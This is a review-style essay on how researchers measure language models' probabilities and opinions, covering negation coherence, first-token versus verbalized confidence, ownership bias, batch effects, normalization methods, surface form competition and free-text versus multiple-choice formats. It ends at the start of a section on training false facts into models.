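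The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what the noise between repeated calls would produce. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the average difference was 0.293. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen gave both the statement and its negation less than 0.5, which amounts to rejecting both. On average, it gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". Asking only the positive question would therefore suggest that Qwen rejects entailment, while asking only the negative one would suggest that it leans towards entailment.

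Confidence predicted coherence better in Jev than in Qwen. When Jev gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of its probabilities for the label and the label's negation was off from 1 by 0.142 on average. This error fell to 0.018 when the label's probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9. The corresponding errors for Qwen were 0.296 and 0.272. Much of the error in Qwen's confident answers came from labels that it was sure did not apply, but whose negations it failed to affirm.

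A label's probability in the choice question also differed from its yes/no probability, by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen. If the yes/no probabilities were wrong only in their total, dividing each by that total would remove the difference. After this rescaling, the average difference was 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen, so the labels' relative probabilities differed between the two formats too. Since every prompt stated that exactly one label applied, this is a real inconsistency.

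Some of the incoherence may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues used only one phrasing per question form, and for Jev the two ways of describing "not X" differed by 0.060, about as much as the error on negation pairs. The results for Qwen may not carry over to larger models or to models that reason before answering. Li and colleagues cite another comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

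### One model, two readouts, opposite errors

Qwen's verbalized probabilities for a statement and its negation totalled 1.054 on average, while its first-token probabilities totalled 0.736. Li and colleagues used the same weights and questions for both measurements, and changed only the instruction about how to answer and the method of obtaining the probabilities.

| Result on 480 pairs | Qwen, first token | Qwen, verbalized |
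|---|---|---|
| Average total for a statement and its negation | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Average distance of the total from one | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Denied both | 196 | 10 |
| Affirmed both | 4 | 47 |

Qwen appears too reluctant to affirm things when judged only by its first-token probabilities, and slightly too willing when judged only by its verbalized ones. If Qwen has one coherent set of credences, neither method reproduces it.

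Averaging the two readouts would not solve the problem, because the average total would be 0.895, which is further from one than the verbalized total of 1.054. The errors also follow different patterns. The first-token readout was too low for every form of question, while nearly all of the verbalized excess came from the negated statements. The verbalized numbers were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair with one of each sums to exactly one, but a pair with 0.95 twice misses by 0.90. This explains why the verbalized readout had the larger average error even though only 12% of its pairs missed by more than 0.1, compared with 19% for Jev.

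Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout and not from the model's underlying judgement. The same doubt applies to any single test of a model's coherence. A total of 0.71 may reflect how the model distributes probability over the tokens "yes" and "no" more than what it believes about the labels.

### Totals of 200 and 300 percent

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports much larger excesses in an experiment with four-option MMLU exam questions and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For each question, the researchers inserted the four options one at a time as the answer and asked the model whether that answer was correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "true", as a percentage and as a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

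One version of the prompt put the answer where the model's own reply would be, and the other put it in the user's message. In both versions, the confidence in the four options should total 100%. Depending on the readout, the total averaged between about 198% and 315% when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and between about 135% and 243% when it came from the user.

With a total of 315%, even a model that gave the right option 100% would have given the three wrong ones about 72% each on average. A researcher using a threshold of 70% would then attribute belief in several mutually exclusive answers. Missing alternatives do not explain the high total, because the prompt listed all four options every time.

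Moving an answer from the user's message to the model's reply raised confidence in it by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. That would be reasonable in ordinary use, where a model's reply is evidence of what it found probable, but here the researchers had written all four replies. A slight difference in the prompts' wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other) may account for part of the gap. GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 8 to 22 points, so the effect is not confined to small open models.

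Ownership of the answers cannot explain the whole excess, because the totals stayed above 100% when the user supplied the answers. Presenting an answer on its own for judgement seems to raise confidence in it.

### One conversation or several

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found incoherent probabilities in language models by checking them against identities that hold for any coherent probabilities, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) say that this work covered only simple cases with two events. They tested forecasts of political, economic and other events, and also varied whether they asked the questions in the same conversation.

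Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B on three rules of probability, using ten scenarios they wrote for each rule. Extensionality requires that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Normalization requires that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive events sum to one. Monotonicity requires that an event be no more probable than one it entails. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%.

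When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions shared one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario out of 30 for Gemma. (These are counts of violations and do not measure their size. A Dutch book is possible however small the gap.)

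Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but carry no common representation from one conversation to the next. The results also fit another explanation, that in a shared conversation the model reads the numbers it has already given and chooses the next one to match, so the whole set depends on the first answer. Changing the order of the questions would help distinguish these explanations. The probabilities should stay roughly the same if they came from stable credences, but should shift with whichever question came first if the model calculated them from its earlier answers.

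A smaller difference of the same kind appears in recent commercial models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probabilities of statements about invented people. For example, one statement was that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living, and another was that he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. A combined statement like the second cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Jhang subtracted the probability given to the less likely part from the probability given to the combination. This difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when each statement had its own call than when one call contained all the statements. The result held for Claude Sonnet 5.5, an OpenAI model and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

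With Jev, however, Li and colleagues found that sending all ten questions about an item in a single request changed the answers no more than repeating an identical call did. Putting questions in one request therefore does not make Jev consistent, presumably because it does not use its answer to one question when it computes the next.

#### Judging unrelated items together

The influence that makes related answers agree can also affect unrelated answers. To save money, people often ask a language model to grade many unrelated items in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave models 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and compared the decisions.

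The new batches changed 11 to 22% of the decisions of five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on two tasks, flagging harmful comments and grading short student answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed fewer decisions, by at least 6.5 percentage points. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, the new batches changed 6 to 15% of decisions. On an easier task, rating reviews by stars, they changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of the smaller models' decisions.

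In one case, a model graded a student's correct answer separately and gave "correct" a probability of 0.97. Its verdict on the same answer varied between batches despite its high confidence. It marked the answer "partial" in one batch and "correct" in another, each time with a probability that rounds to 1.00.

Xie and Alanwar then edited single runs to find the source of the influence. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9 to 26%. These changes are not visible in accuracy figures, because some items move up while others move down, and the models' overall ability to separate the classes barely changed. Repetition does not fully solve the problem, since a majority vote over fifteen random batches still disagreed with the verdicts on single items in 8 to 18% of cases.

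These were verdicts, not credences, and the items had no logical connection. Still, they show why agreement within a prompt is ambiguous evidence. When the questions share a conversation, the numbers fit together but may depend on what else the researcher asked. Asking each question in a separate conversation exposes contradictions that a shared one would hide.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

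If a model is asked about competing answers separately and its confidences add up to more than 1, an obvious fix is to divide each by their total. Open questions don't come with a list of competing answers, so *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the model generate them.

They attribute the excess to suggestibility. Seeing a claim makes a model more confident in it when the model knows little about the subject. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They assume that this effect inflates confidence in related claims by roughly the same factor, β, so that dividing by β recovers the underlying confidence.

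The method first takes the model's answer, c₀, and collects other answers that the model considers likely. It asks for the confidence f in each one separately. This matters because a model that sees all the answers together can make its numbers total 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the excess that the method is meant to measure. The corrected confidence is

corrected f(c₀) = f(c₀) / β

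β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × r(c)), summing over the rivals c

The weight u reduces the influence of rivals that repeat one another, and r reduces the influence of rivals that are compatible with c₀. Both rely on a separate classifier that estimates whether one claim entails or contradicts another. The uniqueness weight u(c) is one divided by the sum of the probabilities that each claim in the set of rivals, including c itself, entails c, so two wordings of one answer get 1/2 each. The contradiction weight r(c) is the probability that c and c₀ contradict each other, averaged over the two orders in which the classifier can read them.

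For the invented model, suppose that the generated claims and their separate yes/no probabilities are as follows.

| Claim about the capital | Confidence | u | r | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Canberra (the model's answer) | 0.80 | | | 0.80 |
| It is Sydney | 0.35 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.175 |
| It is the city of Sydney | 0.35 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.175 |
| It is Melbourne | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
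| It is a planned city | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.40 |

Canberra's corrected confidence is 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57. Without the weights, the method would count Sydney twice and treat "a planned city" as a competitor to Canberra, although Canberra is a planned city. β would then be 2.45, and Canberra's confidence would fall to 0.33.

The method divides each confidence by the sum of the confidences or by 1, whichever is larger, so it never raises a confidence. If the model gave Canberra 0.30 and the other answers 0.20 altogether, dividing by 0.50 would double the confidence in Canberra to 0.60, but the sum may be low only because the right answer is not in the set.

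Wang and Stengel-Eskin's full method, DINCo, averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. They tested it on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows expected calibration error.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Divided by β | Share of samples | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
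| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.088 |

Division reduced the error in every row. Averaging with the samples usually reduced it further, though for Qwen3-1.7B division alone did better. Without the weights, division raised Qwen3-8B's error from 0.240 to 0.358, so normalising over a carelessly chosen set of alternatives can be worse than not normalising.

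A larger excess can be a sign that the model's answer is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin generated ten claims for each TriviaQA question, and Qwen3-8B's total confidence in them tended to be higher on the questions it got wrong. A model that accepts several incompatible answers probably doesn't know the right one, whichever it gives first.

Better calibration does not show that the corrected numbers are the model's credences. Dividing the numbers by a common factor does not change their ratios, and the ratios were part of the problem in Li and colleagues' test, where rescaling barely reduced the disagreement with the choice question. The method also can lower the numbers but cannot raise them. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for the three labels totalled 0.71, so β would be 1 and the numbers would stay too low.

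### Comparing confidence across questions

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, ask models which of two answers they are more confident in instead of asking for probabilities, because models state the same few numbers too often to be useful. In earlier work that they cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of all examples. Comparing two answers may be easier for a model than scoring each one, as it often is for people.

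The model first answers every question in a set. The researcher then shows it two of the questions with its answers and asks which answer it is more confident in. The model compares each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random. Some pairs are never compared, and some results contradict each other, but methods for ranking chess players can turn the comparisons into scores.

With Elo ratings, every question starts at 1,000. Before each comparison, the ratings of the eventual winner, S_w, and loser, S_l, imply a probability that the winner would win:

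P(winner wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_l − S_w) / K))

After the comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a setting the researcher chooses. Two questions rated 1,000 have even chances, so with K = 20 the winner moves to 1,010 and the loser to 990. If the winner is next compared with a question rated 1,000, its chance of winning is 0.76. Another win would add only 4.8 points, but a loss would subtract 15.2 because it would be more surprising. The algorithm goes through the comparisons repeatedly until the ratings settle.

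The Bradley-Terry model gives each question a positive score s and sets the probability that question i beats question j at s_i / (s_i + s_j), which is Luce's formula for two options. Fitting it to all the comparisons at once gives the scores that make the observed results most probable, subject to a penalty on extreme values. If the language model preferred one question to another in three out of four comparisons, and there were no other data or penalty, the first question's score would be three times the second's. Whichever method they use, Shrivastava and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

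They judged the scores by letting the model skip the questions it was least sure of. The measure averages the model's accuracy over every number of skipped questions, and it is highest when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions came from 14 multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Gain over a stated confidence | Gain over repeated stated confidences |
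|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

These gains are slightly overstated because they use the best ranking method for each model. The average also includes some losses. For example, on questions about common misconceptions, repeated stated confidences worked better for both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o reason before each comparison lowered its average slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, while hiding its answers lowered it to 81.9%. Much of the signal therefore comes from judging the particular answer, not just the question's difficulty.

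This method scores the answer "Canberra" by ranking it among the model's answers to other questions. The score therefore depends on which questions those are, and it is not a credence. "Canberra" might score close to 1 in a set of hard chemistry problems and close to 0 in a set of one-digit sums, even if the model is equally sure of the capital in both cases. The scores also do not have to satisfy any rule about what they add up to. They can help someone decide which answers to check first, but a score above 0.7 would not show that the model believes an answer.

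### Asking for several estimates at once

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. In late 2026, Jhang tested a version of this on language models by asking for five probability estimates for the same statement, each with a weight, and taking the weighted mean. For the truck-driving birdwatcher, one model answered 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.9%.

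Jhang preregistered 45 tests on five model configurations, covering familiar biases such as hindsight and anchoring (being drawn towards an irrelevant number). Some tests compared the two formats, and others measured a bias with a single estimate. Eleven found an effect in a definite direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about. In that test, after being told that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability of 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further away. This may be partly because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their mean. But on the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer moved about 4 points closer to 100%.

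A later experiment measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them to average its estimates. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems that require updating a probability and by 2.05 points on problems that combine the success rates of two groups. It also widened the gap between two equivalent wordings of the group problems by 3.88 points. Jhang then averaged the same estimates with and without the weights, and the results differed by less than 0.07 points.

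For questions with three exclusive and exhaustive options, Jhang reports that asking for all three probabilities in one reply and then normalising them made the probabilities somewhat more accurate. Jhang did not confirm any improvement in how often the model picked the right option.

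## Comparisons of multiple-choice and free-text answers

Asking about each answer in a separate question removes the list of options, but the researcher still has to name the answers. With a free-text question, the model supplies the answers itself, so the alternatives to "Canberra" are all the other strings it could write. Removing the list lowered accuracy in Chhikara's experiment. Free-text answers also split the probability of an answer among its wordings, so someone has to decide which replies give the same answer.

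### One answer in several wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "surface form competition" for the way different wordings of the same answer split probability between them. In their example, "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, so a researcher who scores only "computer" misses any probability the model gives to "PC".

Suppose a second invented model gives these probabilities to its replies about Australia's capital.

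| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "Canberra, in the ACT" | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.35 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

A researcher who compares only the strings "Canberra" and "Sydney" will conclude that the model favours Sydney, with a share of 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer reverses the result, because Canberra has 0.60 in total and Sydney 0.37.

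*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the amount of competition as

competition = Σ [P(all wordings of an option) − P(the listed wording)], summing over the options

which is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 here. Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the same paper gives a check that doesn't require it. If the strings outside the list have less probability in total than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot change which option wins. In the table, the other strings have 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so it can.

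Suppose a prompt that asks for only the city's name raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.60, leaving 0.33 for "Sydney" and 0.07 for other strings. Canberra would rank first even if all of the other strings were wordings of Sydney, since Sydney's total would then be only 0.40. The size of the credence is still uncertain, because Canberra's total could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the 0.07 belongs to wordings of Canberra.

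Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the string's probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task. If the model gives "Canberra" 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.35 after the question, but 0.05 and 0.10 after a prompt that asks for some Australian city, the corrected scores are 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 and 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5, so Canberra ranks first. These scores are not credences, because they measure how much the question raised each string's probability. A string that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 would score 10, higher than either city.

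### The first token and the written answer

Lettered options reduce the number of ways to word an answer, but a model might not start its reply with a letter. Xinpeng Wang, Bolei Ma and colleagues (2024) reported in *"My Answer is C"* that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, with Canberra as option A and Sydney as option B. It gives 0.90 to "My" as its first token, 0.06 to "B" and 0.04 to "A". Rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to 1 gives Sydney 0.60. But the model usually goes on to write "My answer is A", choosing the letter only after "is". The 0.60 describes only the tenth of its replies that start with "A" or "B". Recording the labels' combined probability before rescaling, as Li and colleagues do, would expose the problem.

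### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang measured how much the text before an answer affects comparisons of stated confidence and token confidence as guides to accuracy. Earlier comparisons had reached conflicting conclusions, and those that changed the prompt had usually changed the model's answer too.

Kim and Kang avoided this by keeping the answer fixed. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, then saved the answer, the stated probability and a label for whether the answer was correct. Next they placed the saved answer after three different texts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time:

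- the plain question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message
- the plain question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply
- the original request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply, which is where the model had produced the answer

Only the token confidence could change, so any change in the comparison had to come from the context. Kim and Kang compared stated and token confidence using expected calibration error and AUROC, which is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The gap on each measure is the difference between the two results. The table gives the average size of the gap, and of its shift between the first and third contexts, across five open models and four question sets.

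| Measure | Gap after the plain question | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.304 | 0.287 |
| AUROC | 0.145 | 0.189 |

The context thus changed the comparison by about as much as the difference researchers were trying to measure. On either measure, the context changed which kind of confidence did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The average token confidence in the same answers was 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 after the original request. A researcher with a cut-off of 0.7 would attribute far fewer beliefs after the plain question than after the original request.

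The context changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the level of the scores. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 for token confidence but stayed at 0.702 for stated confidence.

Telling the model to reply with only a short guess removed most of the gap in AUROC, while moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply made little difference. Surface-form competition is a likely explanation. After a plain question, a model may well reply in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the bare answer, and the instruction rules out most of those sentences. The results for multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. When the models saw a list and had to reply with a letter, the shift in AUROC averaged only 0.043 and which method did better never changed, although one of the five models still had large shifts in calibration error.

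Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang asked the models to rate their confidence in answers that included two accepted names for the same thing. The models gave the dataset's preferred name 0.114 more confidence than the alternative, but gave a right answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one.

### Dice, coins and diagnoses

Another kind of comparison gives the model an unfinished text instead of a question. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues) tests whether models that can state a probability also write text that agrees with it. The probabilities a model gives to the possible continuations are sometimes called its *revealed belief*.

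In the multiple-choice version, a model might have to pick the probability that two dice add up to 7. In the other version, it reads a text that says someone has rolled two dice and stops just before the total. Mondal and colleagues take the probability the model assigns to each total from "2" to "12" as the next token, rescale these probabilities to sum to one, and compare them with the true chances.

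Ten open models, chosen to represent the state of the art in late 2025, generally did well on the multiple-choice questions. In simple coin-flip texts, most also gave the highest probability to the most likely result. They did this much less often when the text mentioned an earlier flip, though most still answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. Partial information about a dice roll had a similar effect. The models favoured the right result when the information left only one possibility, but often favoured an unlikely one when it left several.

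Mondal and colleagues' main example concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The text gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among staff inside and outside surgical wards, and says that 18% of staff work in those wards. The weighted averages are 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety. When asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 0.9996 to the correct option, 11%. But when completing a sentence about which condition Sam most likely has, it assigned 0.991 to "anxiety". It then calculated both averages correctly and still called anxiety the most likely condition.

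The answer is wrong, but the two probabilities do not contradict each other, because they come from different questions. To name the most likely condition, the model has to do three calculations and compare the results before it writes the first word of the diagnosis. Someone could correctly give anxiety 11% without working out that burnout is more likely. A model that had done the calculations correctly should put almost all its probability on "burnout" at that point, even though Sam's chance of burnout is only 15%, so the 0.991 does not express near-certainty that Sam has anxiety.

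The dice texts are more like the multiple-choice questions, but reading the models' continuations of them as credences is also doubtful. In a related test, the text described several lettered outcomes as equally likely. The table shows the probability that three of the models gave to "A".

| Model | Two outcomes (true chance 0.50) | Four outcomes (0.25) | Six outcomes (0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
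| Qwen3-235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Gemma may have no false belief about the odds. Someone writing such a text with no reason to prefer any outcome may pick the first, and next-token probabilities reflect what writers do. The same explanation could apply to the effect of earlier events. Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces of a die nearly equal probabilities until the text mentioned a previous roll, and then gave a repeat of that result too much or too little probability. Writers may mention an earlier roll because it matters to the story. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the text that models produce than about their credences. Someone who relies on that text for a diagnosis has reason to worry whether or not the model's credences are wrong.

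This method also has an option set, because the researcher decides which continuations count. The excluded tokens received at most about 0.02 of the probability in the dice texts, but they received 0.25 for one Mistral model in the diagnosis texts. That model often started with asterisks, which put the diagnosis in bold.

### Political opinions with and without a list

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to questions of opinion, using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, such as that all authority should be questioned, and a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

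When the prompt listed these options but did not tell the model to pick one, all ten models often failed to choose. Even the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and four models never gave a valid answer. Of the 100 invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues read, 95 stressed that the model cannot express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides. Most earlier studies had added an instruction to pick an option, which makes a model appear to have an opinion where it would otherwise have given such a reply.

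Röttger and colleagues then removed the list for two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They asked for free text, such as a blog post about the proposition, and told the models to agree or disagree clearly. GPT-4 sorted the replies into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200 replies.

Each format was tested with ten wordings of the prompt. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when it chose from a list of answers, but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same for 23 propositions, including one where it agreed every time when given the list and disagreed every time in free text. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition.

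Unstable answers cannot explain this pattern by themselves. Small changes of wording also made the models contradict themselves in the multiple-choice format, on 14 propositions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. But random changes should go in both directions, so the models must have had some tendency to agree when choosing from the list, to disagree when writing an essay, or both.

A researcher could test for a tendency to agree by also asking about the opposite of each proposition, since a model with that tendency would accept both. Röttger and colleagues mention earlier work by Hartmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the propositions were negated, as we would expect if it tended to agree. Comparing survey answers with blog posts also changes more than the list of alternatives, because writing a blog post is a different kind of task from answering a survey.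 The comparison therefore does not show which format, if either, gives the model's real opinion.

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, repeated the comparison with six open models and 156,240 responses. Most of their prompts also told the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Without a persona, Llama 3 again agreed with the propositions more often when it chose from a list and disagreed more often in free text, where it also refused or stayed neutral more often. The difference grew when it answered as someone on the far right, and its free-text replies then disagreed with the propositions 90% of the time. In every model, the formats differed much less for left-leaning personas, so no single correction for format would suit every prompt.

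Some of the difference may come from the grading. The language model that sorted the free-text answers was right 87% of the time. Even if the two formats had identical answers, a grader with that error rate could make their distributions differ by up to 0.13 in total variation distance.

### Ratings, choices and the model's own answer

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the same 5,144 descriptions of dilemmas to open models in 35 configurations, using three formats. The models rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote their own responses. Software then scored the results for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence.

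In one case, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won every paired comparison. The model's own reply was about legal options and safety.

Most models were more consistent than this between ratings and choices. In the 17 configurations with enough data, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The rankings of the ten values based on ratings and on choices had a median correlation of 0.73, compared with only 0.43 for ratings and free text and 0.50 for choices and free text.

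The lower figures may be partly due to the scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scorers on the same free-text answers. The main one found no value in 47% of them, while the other four found at least one value in 96 to 97%. The share of answers in which a scorer found several values ranged from almost none to almost all. For this reason, Chetvergov and colleagues do not claim that any of the models has one value profile across formats.

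The researchers also had each model choose between its own free-text answer and a response they had supplied. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79 in the 17 configurations that met all the requirements, so a typical model chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of the comparisons.

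If that preference is about content, the formats disagree partly because the original list did not include the answer the model would have given. But the model may also prefer its own style, or favour an answer because it assigns the wording a high probability. A researcher could separate these explanations by having someone rewrite the model's answer in the style of the other options.

### Does forcing a choice weaken or strengthen an opinion?

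Researchers disagree about how forced choice changes the opinions they measure. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *GYROval*, a paper on a test of cultural values. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers approach random choice after correction for the order and labels of the options, which suggests that forced choice makes opinions look weak.

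Kabir and colleagues found that culture affected models' answers more strongly when the models had no fixed list of options. Didenko and colleagues present this as the opposite case, but it too could mean that forced choice weakens opinions, so the two results may not conflict.

CDEval's developers provide better evidence that forced choice strengthens opinions. Their test requires the model to pick a side, but when they let GPT-4 answer in free text, five of its six replies were balanced. Six replies are very few, but Röttger and colleagues' experiment also produced many two-sided replies. However, Moore and colleagues, whom the review also cites, found answers relatively consistent across the two formats.

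The same model can show both effects, depending on whether a researcher looks at single answers or averages. If a model has no view on a question and always picks the first option, each answer looks like a firm opinion, but the average over both orders is 50%. Another model might support one side in 80% of its free-text replies. If the position of the options decides half of its forced choices and its opinion decides the rest, its average over both orders is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 65%, so its opinion looks weaker than it does in free text.

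The position of an option had a significant effect on such choices in all 18 of the configurations that Chetvergov and colleagues could test, though the effect was usually small. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed in their own test, so position could also have affected their results. They could identify which option raises a model's score for 141 questions, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always picked the second option would therefore seem to have strong and consistent values. They report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the records omit the pilot's size and which models it included.

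### Deciding what a free-text reply says

Researchers can grade free-text answers to factual questions by comparing them with reference answers. A program can compare the strings, or a language model can grade the answers, as GPT-4o-mini did in Chhikara (2025). A grader with a reference only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which is usually easier than judging whether an answer is true.

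Rules that grade answers by matching strings make predictable mistakes. Kim and Kang's main rule accepts a reply if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so if the reference answer is "Canberra", it would accept "Sydney or Canberra". Their stricter rule requires an exact match and would reject "Canberra, in the ACT". On the same replies, average accuracy was 0.106 lower under the stricter rule. Switching rules also changed the difference in calibration error between stated and token confidence by 0.181, when they measured token confidence after the plain question.

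Matching replies to one reference answer is enough to measure accuracy but not credences. The grader puts every wrong city in the same category, so a model that outputs "Sydney" in 40% of its replies gets the same score as one that divides that 40% among eight wrong cities. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to group the wrong answers by meaning.

The grader's categories are also a set of options, though the model doesn't see them. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, "neither" covered refusals, replies that argued both sides and any other reply without a clear position. An undecided model and one that declined to discuss the subject therefore got the same label, although only the first gives any reason to attribute a credence near one half.

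Suppose a researcher asks a language model for Australia's capital 100 times. Fifty replies name Canberra, 20 name Sydney, 20 are "Canberra, I think, but it could be Sydney", and 10 are refusals. The share for Canberra depends on how the grader counts the hedged replies and the refusals.

| Treatment of unclear replies | Share for Canberra |
|---|---|
| Keep them all, but count none for Canberra | 50 / 100 = 0.50 |
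| Drop hedged replies and refusals | 50 / 70 = 0.71 |
| Count hedged replies for Canberra and drop refusals | 70 / 90 = 0.78 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the same replies can lead to opposite attributions. Dropping unclear replies is especially risky because models may hedge most when they are unsure, and the remaining replies would then make them look too confident. Researchers also drop some replies for reasons unrelated to confidence. Kim and Kang dropped about 10% of one model's replies to one set of questions, mostly because long answers reached the length limit before the model stated a probability.

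More detailed categories would separate hedges from refusals, but it would still be unclear what credence a hedge expresses. "Canberra, I think" might express a credence of 0.6 or 0.9. The researcher could ask the model for a probability, but this would bring back the problems of stated confidence. Alternatively, the researcher could report the share under each rule and attribute a belief only if every share is above the cut-off.

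## Tests on models trained to believe a false fact

When two formats give conflicting results for an ordinary model, researchers can't check what it learned about the subject, because its training text is too large to search for every relevant passage. Some avoid this problem by choosing a false claim, writing text to train it into a model, and keeping a copy without that training for comparison. If a format gives the two copies different scores, the training caused the difference. The researchers still can't tell which format is right, because they know what they taught the model but not what it came to believe.

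### How researchers implant a claim

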